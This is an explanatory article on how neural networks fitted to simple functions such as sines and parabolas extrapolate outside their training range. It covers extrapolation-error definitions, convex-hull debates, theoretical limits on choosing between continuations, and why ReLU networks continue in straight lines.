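# How neural networks trained on simple functions extrapolate beyond their training range

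## Fitting a function on one range and testing it on another

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The trained network returns an output for any input, including inputs unlike any of the examples. Predicting between the examples is called interpolation, and predicting beyond them is called extrapolation.

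Researchers can study extrapolation with very small experiments. They train a network on examples of a familiar function, such as a sine or a parabola, from one interval, then look at what the network returns outside it. Because they know the function's true value at every point, they can see every error. A system also extrapolates, on a larger scale, when it applies a goal or reward function learned in one range of situations to situations of another kind.

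### A network and its training

The simplest network of interest takes one number x and passes it through a single hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = c + a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘx + bₘ)

Each unit multiplies the input by its own weight wⱼ, adds an offset bⱼ, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function. The network's output is a weighted sum of the results. Without σ, the output would be a straight line however many units the network had. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and equal to z otherwise. Another is tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The graph of a ReLU network is made of connected straight pieces, and with one layer, each unit adds at most one corner. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer into the next. "Feedforward" means signals run only in that direction, and many papers use the older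 name multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

The usual measure of how badly a network fits its training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the squared loss, the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over those examples. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favours small weights where these still fit the data. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a new, usually smaller, set of examples.

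Inside the training interval, the networks fit the function well, and more data improves the fit. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² with one-layer networks of twelve ReLU units. As the number of evenly spaced examples rose from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of corners the networks effectively used rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the gain therefore came from better placement of the corners. Beyond the training data, there are no examples to guide the placement, and a ReLU network soon continues in a straight line.

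### The standard experiment

Haq (2026) ran a version of this experiment in *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)*, a paper on estimating how uncertain a network's predictions are. The targets were a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, the wave 1.54 sin(2.39x), and the parabola 0.43x² − 0.41. For each target, Haq drew 1,024 training inputs uniformly from an interval centred on zero, and 512 more to decide which stage of training to keep. The networks had one hidden layer and about 1,000 weights. Haq then evaluated them on a grid of 2,001 inputs that covered the interval and extended beyond it on both sides, and reported the errors inside and outside the interval separately.

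The *training range* is the interval the training inputs come from. The trained network's *continuation* is its output outside that range. *In-range error* is the average prediction error on new inputs inside the training range, and *out-of-range error* is the average on inputs outside it.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define out-of-range error formally, under the name of extrapolation error. Let g be the true function and f the trained network. Let D be the support of the training distribution (roughly, the set of inputs that could have turned up in training), and let X be some larger set of inputs. Choose a probability distribution P over the part of X that lies outside D, and a loss ℓ such as the squared difference. The extrapolation error of f is then the expected value

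E[ℓ(f(x), g(x))], with x drawn from P.

Extrapolation error depends heavily on P, the distribution of test inputs, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the test range. Suppose a network fits x² perfectly up to x = 1 and then continues along the tangent, 2x − 1. Its error at x is (x − 1)², so its mean squared error is 0.2 on inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, but about 1,312 on inputs spread evenly between 1 and 10. Xu and colleagues trained on inputs from −0.5 to 0.5 or from −1 to 1, and tested on ranges that reached as far as 10. They also report percentage errors because the test ranges differ so much in scale.

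Their test sets also don't fully match their own definition, because the test ranges include the training range. With one input, training on [−1, 1] and testing on [−2, 2] puts half of the test inputs in the training range, which lowers the measured error. This effect shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With eight inputs, each drawn from those same intervals, only one test point in 256 falls inside the training range.

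Both protocols use only in-range data to choose which version of the network to keep. If a researcher instead picked the version that extrapolated best, information from outside the range would influence the fit.

In a typical example, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on sin x between −π and π. Its average error was 0.3% of the average size of the target inside that interval and 155.9% between π and 3π. This second error is larger than the 100% that a constant output of zero would have given.

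The pattern holds for other target functions. *Rational ANOVA Networks* (2026) describes a ReLU network trained on 1/(1 + 25x²), a narrow bump, between −1 and 1. The network's mean squared error was 0.00025 inside that interval and 0.11 from there out to ±2.5. In that outer region, its predictions were typically off by about 0.33, while the true value never exceeds 0.04.

In-range error also does not predict how large the error will be outside the training range. In *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025), three networks learned the consolidation of soil (its slow compression under load) from data on the first two years. One used ReLU units, one tanh and one sigmoid (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1). All three fitted the training data to within 2 or 3 mm. When tested out to year ten, the ReLU network was off by 104 mm and the other two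 by 32 mm.

A low average error can also mislead. In Haq's tables for the sine task, the gap between out-of-range and in-range squared error is about 4,210 for a network with dropout, which randomly switches units off, and 1.1 for an ensemble of ten networks. But a flat zero would score about 1.2 on that wave, so the ensemble's low error isn't evidence that it continued the oscillation. Checking that requires looking at the curve, which is easy with one input and one output because the whole function can be plotted next to the true one. This kind of plot isn't possible for a network that classifies photographs, and away from the training data there may be no agreed right answer to compare it with.

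### Early reports

Researchers have studied how neural networks extrapolate since at least the early 1990s. In *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, Barnard and Wessels (1992) examined Kramer and Leonard's finding that multilayer perceptrons behaved anomalously in a diagnosis application. They attributed the problem to a mismatch between the application and the technique, not to a defect in the network. They argued that some applications need interpolation, and that a tool suited to those can fail in applications that need something else. Xu and colleagues cite this paper and one by Haley and Soloway (1992) as early demonstrations that feedforward networks extrapolate badly even on simple polynomials.

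Choy (1993) asked in a Usenet post, *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, how one could be sure that a network trained on cos x between −π and π would also give cos x outside that range. Aguilar and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment 33 years later. Browne (2002), in *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons*, trained networks on an even simpler target, the identity function, whose output equals its input, and found that how the input was encoded markedly affected extrapolation.

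### When there are many inputs

With a single input, it is easy to see where the training range ends. This toy setting leaves out the harder case of a network with hundreds or thousands of inputs, where "outside the training range" needs a definition.

One popular definition of the training range is the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For points on a line, it is the segment from the lowest to the highest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area a rubber band around them would enclose. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) credits Courrieu, in 1994, with first using the hull to define where a feedforward network's predictions are valid.

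Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, defined extrapolation as predicting outside the convex hull of the training data. Under this definition, oddly, almost every prediction in high dimensions is extrapolation unless the training set is enormous. They started from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about points distributed uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost surely lands inside the hull of N earlier ones if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely outside if N is smaller. At d = 100 the threshold is about 11 trillion points. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds that other families of distributions also require exponentially many samples.

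Results for real images are similar. Balestriero and colleagues passed ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, through a trained image network that turns each picture into 512 numbers. They picked some of those numbers at random and checked how many test images fell within the hull of a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. They concluded that current models nearly always extrapolate, and that being outside the hull is therefore a poor indicator of how well a model will perform.

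Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. If the training points lie along an arc, a new point on the arc between two neighbours falls outside the hull of the training points, because the arc bulges away from the straight chord. Measured by position along the arc, however, the new point is still between its neighbours. Bonnasse-Gahot argues that image data similarly lie on a curved, low-dimensional surface folded up in a high-dimensional space.

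Bonnasse-Gahot tested the idea on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. The test compressed the activity of their 128-unit last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a second network that passes data through a narrow bottleneck and then reconstructs it. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy. In those coordinates, most test images fell inside the hull of the training images. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also says that most such cases can count as interpolation along the curved surface.

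Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this reply. In their simulations, data on a one-dimensional curve needed just as many samples to keep new points inside the hull, because the number needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. They also warned that compression can create the appearance of interpolation. No corner of a high-dimensional cube lies inside the hull of the others, but some appeared to when eight popular methods compressed the corners into two dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is arguably more faithful, since the classifiers still work after it. But it preserves what the classifier uses, and an unfamiliar image could differ from the training data in some way that the classifier discards.

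So the dispute is largely about which coordinates to draw the hull in. The two sides have similar views on how well hull membership predicts performance. Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance to the nearest training examples predicts correct classification better than hull membership does, and Balestriero and colleagues call for geometric definitions that track performance more closely.

Other definitions divide the cases differently. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) keeps the hull but separates the points beyond it into two kinds. If every training point lies on one line across a plane, a new point further along the line is an extrapolation, and a point off the line is a "hyperpolation", because it varies in a direction in which the training data did not. Xu and colleagues ignore the hull and define extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training data. In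 some of their experiments, the training points lay on the surface of a sphere and the test points throughout a ball with the same centre. A test point near the centre counts as extrapolation by their definition, even though it is in the middle of the hull. When the training data cover a single interval on a line, all these definitions draw the boundary in practically the same place.

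## What the training data leave undecided outside the range

On a single interval it is clear where the training range ends, but data from inside it do not determine how the function continues beyond it. Take any training inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and any function f that fits the examples perfectly. Then the function

f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ)

fits them perfectly as well, whatever the constant c, because the added product is zero at every training input. Past the last input the product is no longer zero, and a suitable c produces any value at any chosen point there.

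Even if the data gave the exact value of the function at every point up to b, the right-hand end of the training range, they would not determine its values beyond b. Adding c·e^(−1/(x − b)) for x > b, and nothing for x ≤ b, changes the function only beyond b. The added term has derivatives of every order, including at b, so requiring the same of the function would not exclude the altered version.

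### The sine and its Taylor polynomial

Such additions may look contrived. Aguilar and colleagues make the same argument with two ordinary functions, sin x and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial

T(x) = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880,

which consists of the first five terms of the infinite series for the sine. With a training range from −π to π, the two are almost the same function inside it and very different functions outside it:

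| x | sin x | T(x) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 1.000004 | 0.000004 |
| π (boundary) | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 4 | −0.757 | −0.662 | 0.095 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 3π | 0 | 796 | 796 |

The gap grows so fast because the first term missing from T is x¹¹/39,916,800 in size, which increases 2,048-fold when x doubles. Aguilar and colleagues put the root-mean-square gap at 0.0016 inside the training range, about 0.2% of the sine's size, and at about 230 between π and 3π.

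Both functions are smooth and have short formulas, so neither is an obviously unreasonable interpretation of the data. When Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network on each in turn, it made nearly the same errors both times and followed neither function outside the training range.

Universal approximation theorems do not settle how a network behaves outside its training range. They state that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, some network comes as close to it as desired everywhere on that set. Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning via Optimal Approximation*, prove a version with explicit network sizes. For example, if a function of one input between 0 and 1 has values between −100 and 100 and a slope that never exceeds 1 in size, some ReLU network with at most 408 units per layer stays within 0.01 of it throughout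 the interval.

The theorem applies only to the chosen set, and it guarantees that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. Choosing a wider set, say from −3π to 3π, does not remove these limits. A method that can represent more functions can also continue the same data in more ways. On the wider set, the theorem guarantees one network close to the sine and another close to T. Both fit the data from −π to π to within about 0.007, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

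### Choosing between two candidates from noisy data

Suppose a researcher wants to learn which of two known functions, P₁ or P₂, produced the data. Each of the n examples pairs a random input x from the training range with a measurement y, the true function's value at x plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between P₁ and P₂ over the training range.

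Proposition 1 of Aguilar and colleagues limits how well any selection rule can do here. For at least one of the two candidates, the probability that the rule picks it when it is the true one is at most

Φ(√n·ε / (2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The rule may compare training losses, or use cross-validation (which repeatedly holds back part of the data and scores each candidate on it), or compute anything else from in-range data.

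The proof can be read geometrically. The values of P₁ at the n inputs form one point in n-dimensional space, and the values of P₂ form another, about √n·ε away. The measurements form a third point, which noise has moved away from the true candidate. The best rule picks the candidate nearer to the measurements, and it fails when the noise has moved them more than halfway towards the wrong one. The noise has standard deviation σ along the line between the candidates, so the rule succeeds with probability Φ(d/(2σ)), where d is the distance between the candidates. Averaging over the random inputs then gives the bound. Aguilar and colleagues point out that this technique is classical and claim only its application to extrapolation as new.

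With n = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and σ = 0.1, the argument of Φ is 0.158 and the ceiling is about 0.56, barely better than a coin toss. Increasing n to 1,000,000 raises the argument to 5 and the ceiling to almost 1, so the bound excludes almost nothing. The number of examples needed for a given ceiling grows as (σ/ε)², and with these values of σ and ε, a ceiling of 0.95 takes about 108,000.

Proposition 1 is therefore a result about noisy data. Without noise, a single example at a point where P₁ and P₂ differ identifies the right one. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is vacuous for their own sine experiments, which used little or no noise. But if two functions agree exactly inside the training range, as in the smooth construction above, ε is zero and the ceiling is one half at every sample size, so neither more in-range data nor less noise helps to tell them apart.

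In practice a researcher also has to fit the candidates, which causes errors even when the noise is low. Aguilar and colleagues drew 200 examples of sin x from −π to 0, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. They used cross-validation to choose among four linear regressions with different inputs: sin x and cos x; powers of x up to x⁷; powers of x up to x⁹; and x alone. It chose the sine and cosine regression in 244 of 300 runs (81.3%). In the other 56 it chose one of the two higher-degree polynomials, which fit well inside the training range but fail outside it.

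### Sampling just past the boundary

Aguilar and colleagues propose collecting some examples from a strip just past the boundary, where the candidates begin to differ, and keeping the candidate that predicts them best. Their Proposition 2 gives the success probability of the best possible test on the strip. The formula is again Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)), but n is now the number of examples in the strip, and ε is the gap between the candidates at those examples.

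With noise of 0.1, the best test for telling the sine from T succeeds at most 60% of the time on a thousand examples between −π and π. On ten examples at x = 4, less than one unit past the boundary, it succeeds 93% of the time because the gap between the two functions is larger there.

Aguilar and colleagues also derive a minimum width for the strip. If the candidates separate by at least r per unit of distance past the boundary, the root-mean-square gap over a strip of width w is at least r·w/√3. When w = √3·ε/r, this gap is at least as large as the gap inside the training range.

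In the experiment with four regressions, 100 examples from a strip led to the right choice in all 300 runs, but that strip ran from 0 to π and was as wide as the training range itself. Narrower strips did less well. At a width of 0.02, just above the theoretical minimum of about 0.017, the choice was right only 57% to 69% of the time, which is worse than cross-validation. At 0.16, about 5% of the training range, it was right 82% of the time with 25 examples and 90% with 100. At 0.64 the rate was about 99%. The minimum width guarantees that a gap exists, but a small, noisy sample may still fail to detect it.

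The strip also has a more basic limit, which is that it can't distinguish between candidates that agree inside it. A function that follows the sine up to the strip's outer edge and then departs from it still passes the test. In effect, the strip moves the boundary of the training range outwards, and the same problem remains beyond the new boundary.

Proposition 1 resembles the No Free Lunch theorems, which Wolpert introduced in the 1990s. Under these theorems, if every possible assignment of outputs to inputs is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average error on unseen inputs, so even interpolation is impossible. Aguilar and colleagues argue that the remedy for each problem does not solve the other. Assuming that the target is smooth removes the No Free Lunch obstacle to interpolation, but the sine and T are both smooth and remain just as hard to tell apart. Examples from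 just past the boundary distinguish the sine from T, but under the No Free Lunch assumption they would provide no information about any other input. The bound in Proposition 1 also loosens as data accumulate, while the No Free Lunch result does not change.

The claim about smoothness holds only for assumptions that allow both candidates, as the paper acknowledges. Requiring the function to stay between −2 and 2 everywhere, for example, rules out T. We should therefore ask which assumptions rule out enough continuations to allow a prediction, and how far beyond the training range.

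### A limit on the rate of change

One modest assumption is that the function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its slope never exceeds some number L in size. At a distance u past the boundary, the function must then lie within L·u of its value at the boundary. With no further information, the best prediction is the boundary value throughout. Its error is at most L·u, and any other prediction has a larger worst case because the function could have risen or fallen at the full rate.

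For the sine, L = 1. A researcher who knew this, and knew the function up to π, could conclude that its value at 2π lies between −3.14 and 3.14. This range excludes T, which is 11.9 there. But it includes every value the sine takes, so it doesn't help predict the sine at that distance.

Hong and Kratsios show that ReLU networks can achieve this kind of guarantee. For any function with slope limit L, they construct a network with the same limit whose error has two parts. One shrinks towards zero as the network grows, and the other is L times the distance from the region on which they built the approximation. For a single input, they also construct a network that passes through every training point, runs straight between neighbouring points and stays constant beyond the outermost ones. Both results show that such networks exist, but Hong and Kratsios set the weights by construction, and gradient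 descent need not arrive at the same networks.

The training data don't determine L either. They show how steep the function is inside the training range, but it may be steeper outside. The slope of T is at most 1 in absolute value between −π and π but about 21 at 2π.

### Analyticity

A function is analytic if, around every point, it equals a convergent power series. Two analytic functions that agree exactly on an interval agree on the whole line. The smooth addition at the start of this section breaks this rule, so it is not analytic. Knowing an analytic function exactly at every point in the training range would therefore determine its values outside the range.

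Real data are incomplete and inexact. The sine and T are both analytic and differ by at most 0.007 inside the range, but they differ by 11.9 at 2π. A usable guarantee has to limit this growth. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) obtain one in *Into the Danger Zone* by considering how far the function remains analytic and bounded when its input can be a complex number.

The single-input case, taken from earlier work, shows the mechanism. Let the training range be −1 to 1. Ellipses in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1 surround this range. A number ρ > 1 sets the size of each ellipse, which crosses the real line at ±(ρ + 1/ρ)/2. If the function is analytic and bounded inside one of these ellipses, polynomials can approximate it at any real point between the two crossings.

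The limit can be very close to the training range. The bump 1/(1 + 25x²), which a ReLU network in the previous section extrapolated badly, is smooth on the whole real line, but its denominator is zero at the complex points x = ±i/5. The largest ellipse that avoids these points crosses the real line at only 1.02.

Even within the permitted distance, extrapolation can magnify errors in the data. Let ω be the furthest point of interest and let z = ω + √(ω² − 1). For a polynomial of degree n, the approximation error at ω shrinks roughly as (z/ρ)ⁿ, while the fit can magnify data errors by a factor of roughly zⁿ. With ρ = 4 and ω = 1.25, z equals 2, so each extra degree halves the approximation error and doubles the possible magnification. At degree 10, the approximation error has shrunk by a factor of about a thousand, but the polynomial could turn a measurement error of 0.001 into an error of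 about 1. A lower degree limits the magnification, but the error then falls much more slowly.

Adcock and colleagues find that this sacrifice matters less when there are many inputs. They study functions of infinitely many inputs that become smoother in the later ones, with m training examples drawn from a cube. Inside the cube, the error falls as m^(1 − 1/p), apart from logarithmic factors. Here p lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the influence of the later inputs fades faster. The error falls at the same rate in a somewhat larger cube, whatever the distribution of test inputs. They call this a "blessing of high dimensionality". In some cases the test region can extend without limit along the later inputs, but the error then falls more slowly.

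The guarantee covers a larger region if the error is allowed to shrink more slowly as m grows. For example, when the smoothness parameters satisfy ε/‖b‖₁ = 7, an error proportional to 1/m is guaranteed in a cube that extends to 1.25 in every direction. With an error proportional to 1/√m, the cube extends to 1.59.

Under the analyticity assumption of Adcock and colleagues, the out-of-range error goes to zero as accurate data accumulate. Under a slope limit alone, the term L·u remains however many examples there are. Adcock and colleagues point out the same limitation in the usual machine learning bounds, which add to the in-range error a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions.

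Noise still weakens the guarantee. If every measurement may be wrong by up to χ, the error bound scales as χ raised to a power less than one. For p = 1/2 the power is 2/3, so making the measurements a thousand times as precise makes the bound only a hundred times smaller.

The theorem also gives little information about ordinary training. It covers tanh networks designed to imitate polynomials, with hidden weights restricted to a fixed list of values, and these networks perform no better than the polynomials. One experiment, though, used a standard fully connected network trained on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. As the number of examples rose, the network's error fell more slowly outside the training range than inside it, as the theory predicts for suitable functions.

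### A preference for simple differential equations

*Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proposes choosing the simpler continuation. Polynomials, exponentials, sines and tanh networks all satisfy differential equations built from polynomials, and the simpler function is the one whose equation takes fewer bits to write down.

The preference favors the sine over T because the sine satisfies the shorter equation, y″ + y = 0, while T satisfies y″ + y = x⁹/362,880. Choosing the sine fixes the continuation at every distance, which neither a slope limit nor a bound on an ellipse can do. But this choice depends on an assumption about what kind of function produced the data. If T had produced them, the same preference would give an answer wrong by 11.9 at 2π.

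The experiments in the paper do not test this preference directly. They test a related idea, that a model built from more varied parts can follow more kinds of function. Dakhmouche and Gorji compared a standard network of sigmoid units with a sum of sub-networks of different depths, and measured the mean squared error outside the training range:

| Target | Standard network | Sum of sub-networks |
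|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| Complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The change helped a great deal on the sine but roughly quadrupled the error on tanh. On electricity measurements, it reduced the error by 23% over the shortest test window and by 1% over the longest. The training procedure did not measure or reward the simplicity of a differential equation, so the improvement on the sine is evidence for the architecture, not for the selection rule.

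The theoretical support for the architecture is also weak. Dakhmouche and Gorji claim that if all the parts of a model satisfy one fixed linear differential equation, some function fits the data yet lies as far as desired from every function the model can produce. Their proof starts with a distant function and moves it towards the data by at most ε/n at each of the n training inputs, where ε is the permitted total error. These shifts are generally too small to make the function fit. The claim can easily be proved by adding tall spikes between the training inputs, but the resulting function departs from the model inside the training range, so the result has little bearing on extrapolation.

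### Noise that enters before the nonlinearity

According to Aguilar and colleagues, engression, a regression method by Shen and Meinshausen, assumes that the function always rises or always falls (monotonicity) and that noise enters before the nonlinear function acts. It models a measurement as y = g(x + noise) instead of the usual y = g(x) + noise.

The change matters because the noise now moves some inputs past the boundary. Suppose that g is increasing and that the noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. For examples at the boundary b, half of the measurements are values of g at points beyond b. Nobody observes the noise in any single measurement, but because g is increasing, the largest outputs come from the largest noise. The noise is below 0.4 in 90% of cases, so the 90th percentile of the outputs at b is g(b + 0.4). The other percentiles give the rest of the curve up to b + 0.5.

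To use this information, a method has to learn the whole distribution of outputs at each input, because the average at b blends values of g from both sides of the boundary. The method also needs both assumptions. If g could switch between rising and falling, as the sine does, the ranking of the outputs would no longer match the ranking of the noise. If the noise were added after g was applied, the spread of outputs at b would contain no information about g beyond b.

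In-range data can partly test where the noise enters. If noise of constant size enters inside the function, the outputs should spread more widely where g is steep than where it is flat. The data cannot test whether g is monotonic beyond the reach of the noise, which is short when the measurements are precise. In the uniform example, the data contain no information about g more than 0.5 past the boundary.

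## Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A network's architecture and training also limit how it can extrapolate, whatever the target function. Outside the training range, a ReLU network soon follows a straight line, partly because of the shape of its units and partly because of how gradient descent sets their weights.

### One bend per unit

A single hidden unit contributes a·max(0, wx + b) to the output. This is zero on one side of the point x = −b/w and a straight line with slope aw on the other. A sum of m such units has at most m bends.

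To the right of the last bend, every unit with positive w is on and every unit with negative w is off. The slope there is the sum of aw over the units with positive w, and it stays constant as x increases. To the left of the first bend, the slope is the sum of aw over the units with negative w.

In a deeper network, a unit can bend the output at several points because its own input already has bends. The number of bends can be very large, but it is finite. With several inputs, the bends become boundaries that divide the input space into regions, and the network is a linear function plus a constant within each region. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that any ray from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. This is because there are finitely many regions and each is convex,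 so a ray that leaves one cannot return to it.

A ReLU network of any fixed depth and width therefore becomes linear far out in each direction, so it cannot continue a sine wave indefinitely. The linearity result also appears in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020).

### The parabola

Suppose a network has learned f(x) = x² between −3 and 3, and its last straight piece joins the true values at x = 2 and x = 3. That piece has slope (9 − 4)/(3 − 2) = 5, so at x = 10 the network predicts 9 + 5 × 7 = 44, while the true value is 100.

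A shorter last piece improves the prediction only a little. If the piece starts at x = 3 − h, its slope is 6 − h and the prediction at x = 10 is 51 − 7h. Even if its slope exactly matched the parabola's at the edge, the prediction would be 51, which is 49 too low.

More training data from inside the range cannot remove this error. Rocha and colleagues trained twelve-unit networks on the same parabola and range, and extra examples mainly improved the placement of the bends between −3 and 3.

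Straight pieces can also fit a parabola only so closely inside the training range, from −3 to 3. With pieces of equal width h, the largest error is at least f″h²/16, where f″ is the second derivative, here 2. Twelve bends give thirteen pieces, so the largest error is at least about 0.027. Doubling the number of pieces divides this minimum by four. When Rocha and colleagues trained 24 networks of eight different widths, the largest errors were between 1.3 and 14.9 times the minimum for the number of pieces each network used. A wider or better-trained network can therefore fit much more closely inside the range, but it still continues in a straight line beyond it.

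A straight continuation is correct when the target is also straight beyond the training range. The function |x| bends only at zero, so a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero can learn both slopes and, according to Rocha and colleagues, extrapolates with essentially no error. They contrast this with a sawtooth of fifty teeth, which a ReLU network can represent in full, but training on three teeth does not supply the positions of the other corners.

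### Where the last bend falls

A ReLU network has finitely many bends, so it eventually becomes straight, but the last bend could be far outside the training range. For example, a network trained between −3 and 3 might start with a unit max(0, x − 5). This unit is off at every training input, so the squared loss has zero gradient with respect to its weights. Without weight decay, the unit stays unchanged and bends the network's output at x = 5. A unit max(0, 5 − x) is on throughout the training range, so training does adjust it, but if its bend stays at x = 5, it switches off there and also bends the output.

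To find out how much such bends matter, we need to know how gradient descent changes the network at inputs that are not in the training data. The *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK, measures this. Let ∇f(x) be the list of derivatives of the output at x with respect to each of the network's weights and offsets. The kernel is the dot product

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

Suppose gradient descent takes a small step of size η to reduce ½(f(x′) − y′)², the error on one example. The step changes the weights by −η(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′). To a first approximation, it therefore changes the output at any other input x by

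−η(f(x′) − y′)K(x, x′).

If K(x, x′) is large and positive, a gradient step that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x, even if x is far outside the training range. If K(x, x′) is zero, the step has no first-order effect at x.

In an ordinary network, K changes during training because the derivatives depend on the weights. It stays fixed in an idealised case known as the NTK regime. The network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale, and the gradient steps are infinitely small. Each weight then barely moves, although together the changes are enough to fit the data. Averaged over the random starting weights, the trained network is

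f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs and the coefficients α make the function fit the training outputs. The shape of the continuation therefore depends on how K(x, xᵢ) behaves as x moves away from the data.

### Theorem 1: convergence to a line

Xu and colleagues used this description to analyse ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with the squared loss in the NTK regime. They considered the network's average slope between distances t and t + h from the origin in a direction v. They proved (Theorem 1) that as t grows, this slope approaches a constant β, which depends on the direction and the training data. The slope is within ε of β once t is of order 1/ε, so halving ε roughly doubles the distance required.

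The case of one input shows where this rate comes from. In the NTK regime the weights barely move, so the bends stay close to their random starting positions. If w and b both start as independent standard normal variables, the share of units that bend somewhere to the right of t is

arctan(1/t)/π.

The share of units that switch on or off beyond t is 25% at t = 1, 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.32% at t = 100. Only these units can change the slope beyond t, and their combined influence fades as their share shrinks. For networks with several inputs, Xu and colleagues measure the same effect as an angle. Farther from the origin, the offset b matters less to whether a unit is on, so the set of active units converges at a rate of about 1/t.

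An infinitely wide network has bends at every distance, so we can't prove that it becomes straight by counting them. The theorem holds because the distant bends have too little combined effect to keep the network's output curving. It leaves the constant in the rate unspecified, so we can't use it to tell whether the network is nearly straight at the edge of the training range or only much further out.

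### How soon trained networks become straight

To measure this, Xu and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks with two or four layers and widths from 64 to 512. The target functions were quadratics, sums of cosines, sums of square roots, and the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the inputs. Each function took one, two or eight inputs, and each network trained on 20,000 examples. They also varied the learning rate, batch size, starting weights and test range, which gave more than 2,000 combinations in total.

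For each combination, they chose 5,000 random directions and recorded the network's predictions at evenly spaced points, from the edge of the training region to ten radii beyond it. They then fitted a straight line to the predictions in each direction and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means the predictions lie exactly on a line. More than 96% of the values were above 0.99 according to the paper's appendix, but all of them were according to the main text.

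Even clearly curved functions can have an R² close to 0.99. Sampled evenly from x = 1 to x = 11, y = x² has an R² of about 0.96 and y = √x has one of about 0.98. The networks were straighter than either curve, but they could still have bent somewhat just outside the training range.

The networks extrapolated badly on the quadratic, cosine and square-root targets across all these settings. A straight line continued from the edge of the training range ends up too low for a parabola and too high for a square root. For example, the tangent to √x at x = 1 reaches 5.5 at x = 10, where the true value is 3.16.

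The L1 norm has corners, but it is straight along every ray from the origin. Some networks extrapolated it correctly, though success depended more on the training settings than it did for linear targets, which gave good results across many settings.

### Theorem 2: recovering a linear target

A network can continue in a straight line and still get the slope wrong, even if the target is linear. This is easiest to see in a network with one input and no offsets. All its units bend at zero, so units with positive w respond only to positive inputs and units with negative w only to negative ones. In the NTK regime, apart from a constant factor, the kernel is

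K(x, x′) = xx′ if x and x′ have the same sign, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the target is 2x and the only training example is x = 1, y = 2. The trained network outputs 2x for positive inputs but zero for negative inputs, so at x = −10 it predicts 0 instead of −20. More positive examples would not help, because K is zero between them and every negative input. Adding one negative example, such as x = −1, y = −2, makes the network equal 2x everywhere.

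Xu and colleagues prove a version of this for d inputs. If the training set contains d mutually perpendicular vectors and their opposites, a network with one hidden layer in the NTK regime learns a linear target exactly, at every distance. To check the result, they computed the infinitely wide network's predictions directly for 100 randomly rotated training sets of this kind. The test error was zero to within rounding error.

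Their Theorem 2 applies to random examples instead of these carefully chosen ones. The training distribution must cover a connected set that meets every direction from the origin, such as a cube or sphere around it. For a network with one input, this means an interval with zero inside it. As the number of examples grows, the trained network then converges to the linear target everywhere, including outside the training region.

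The proof assumes that the units have no offsets. An offset acts like an extra input that always equals 1, so the training data never cover every direction in the enlarged input space. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an ordinary network with offsets will recover the line exactly.

Xu and colleagues trained networks with 1, 2 or 32 inputs on linear targets and tested them on inputs as large as 50. In training, each input was between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10, or the data lay on spheres of radius 5 or 10. Errors were small when the training data covered all directions, but much larger when it fixed one input at 0.1 or limited some inputs to only positive or only negative values.

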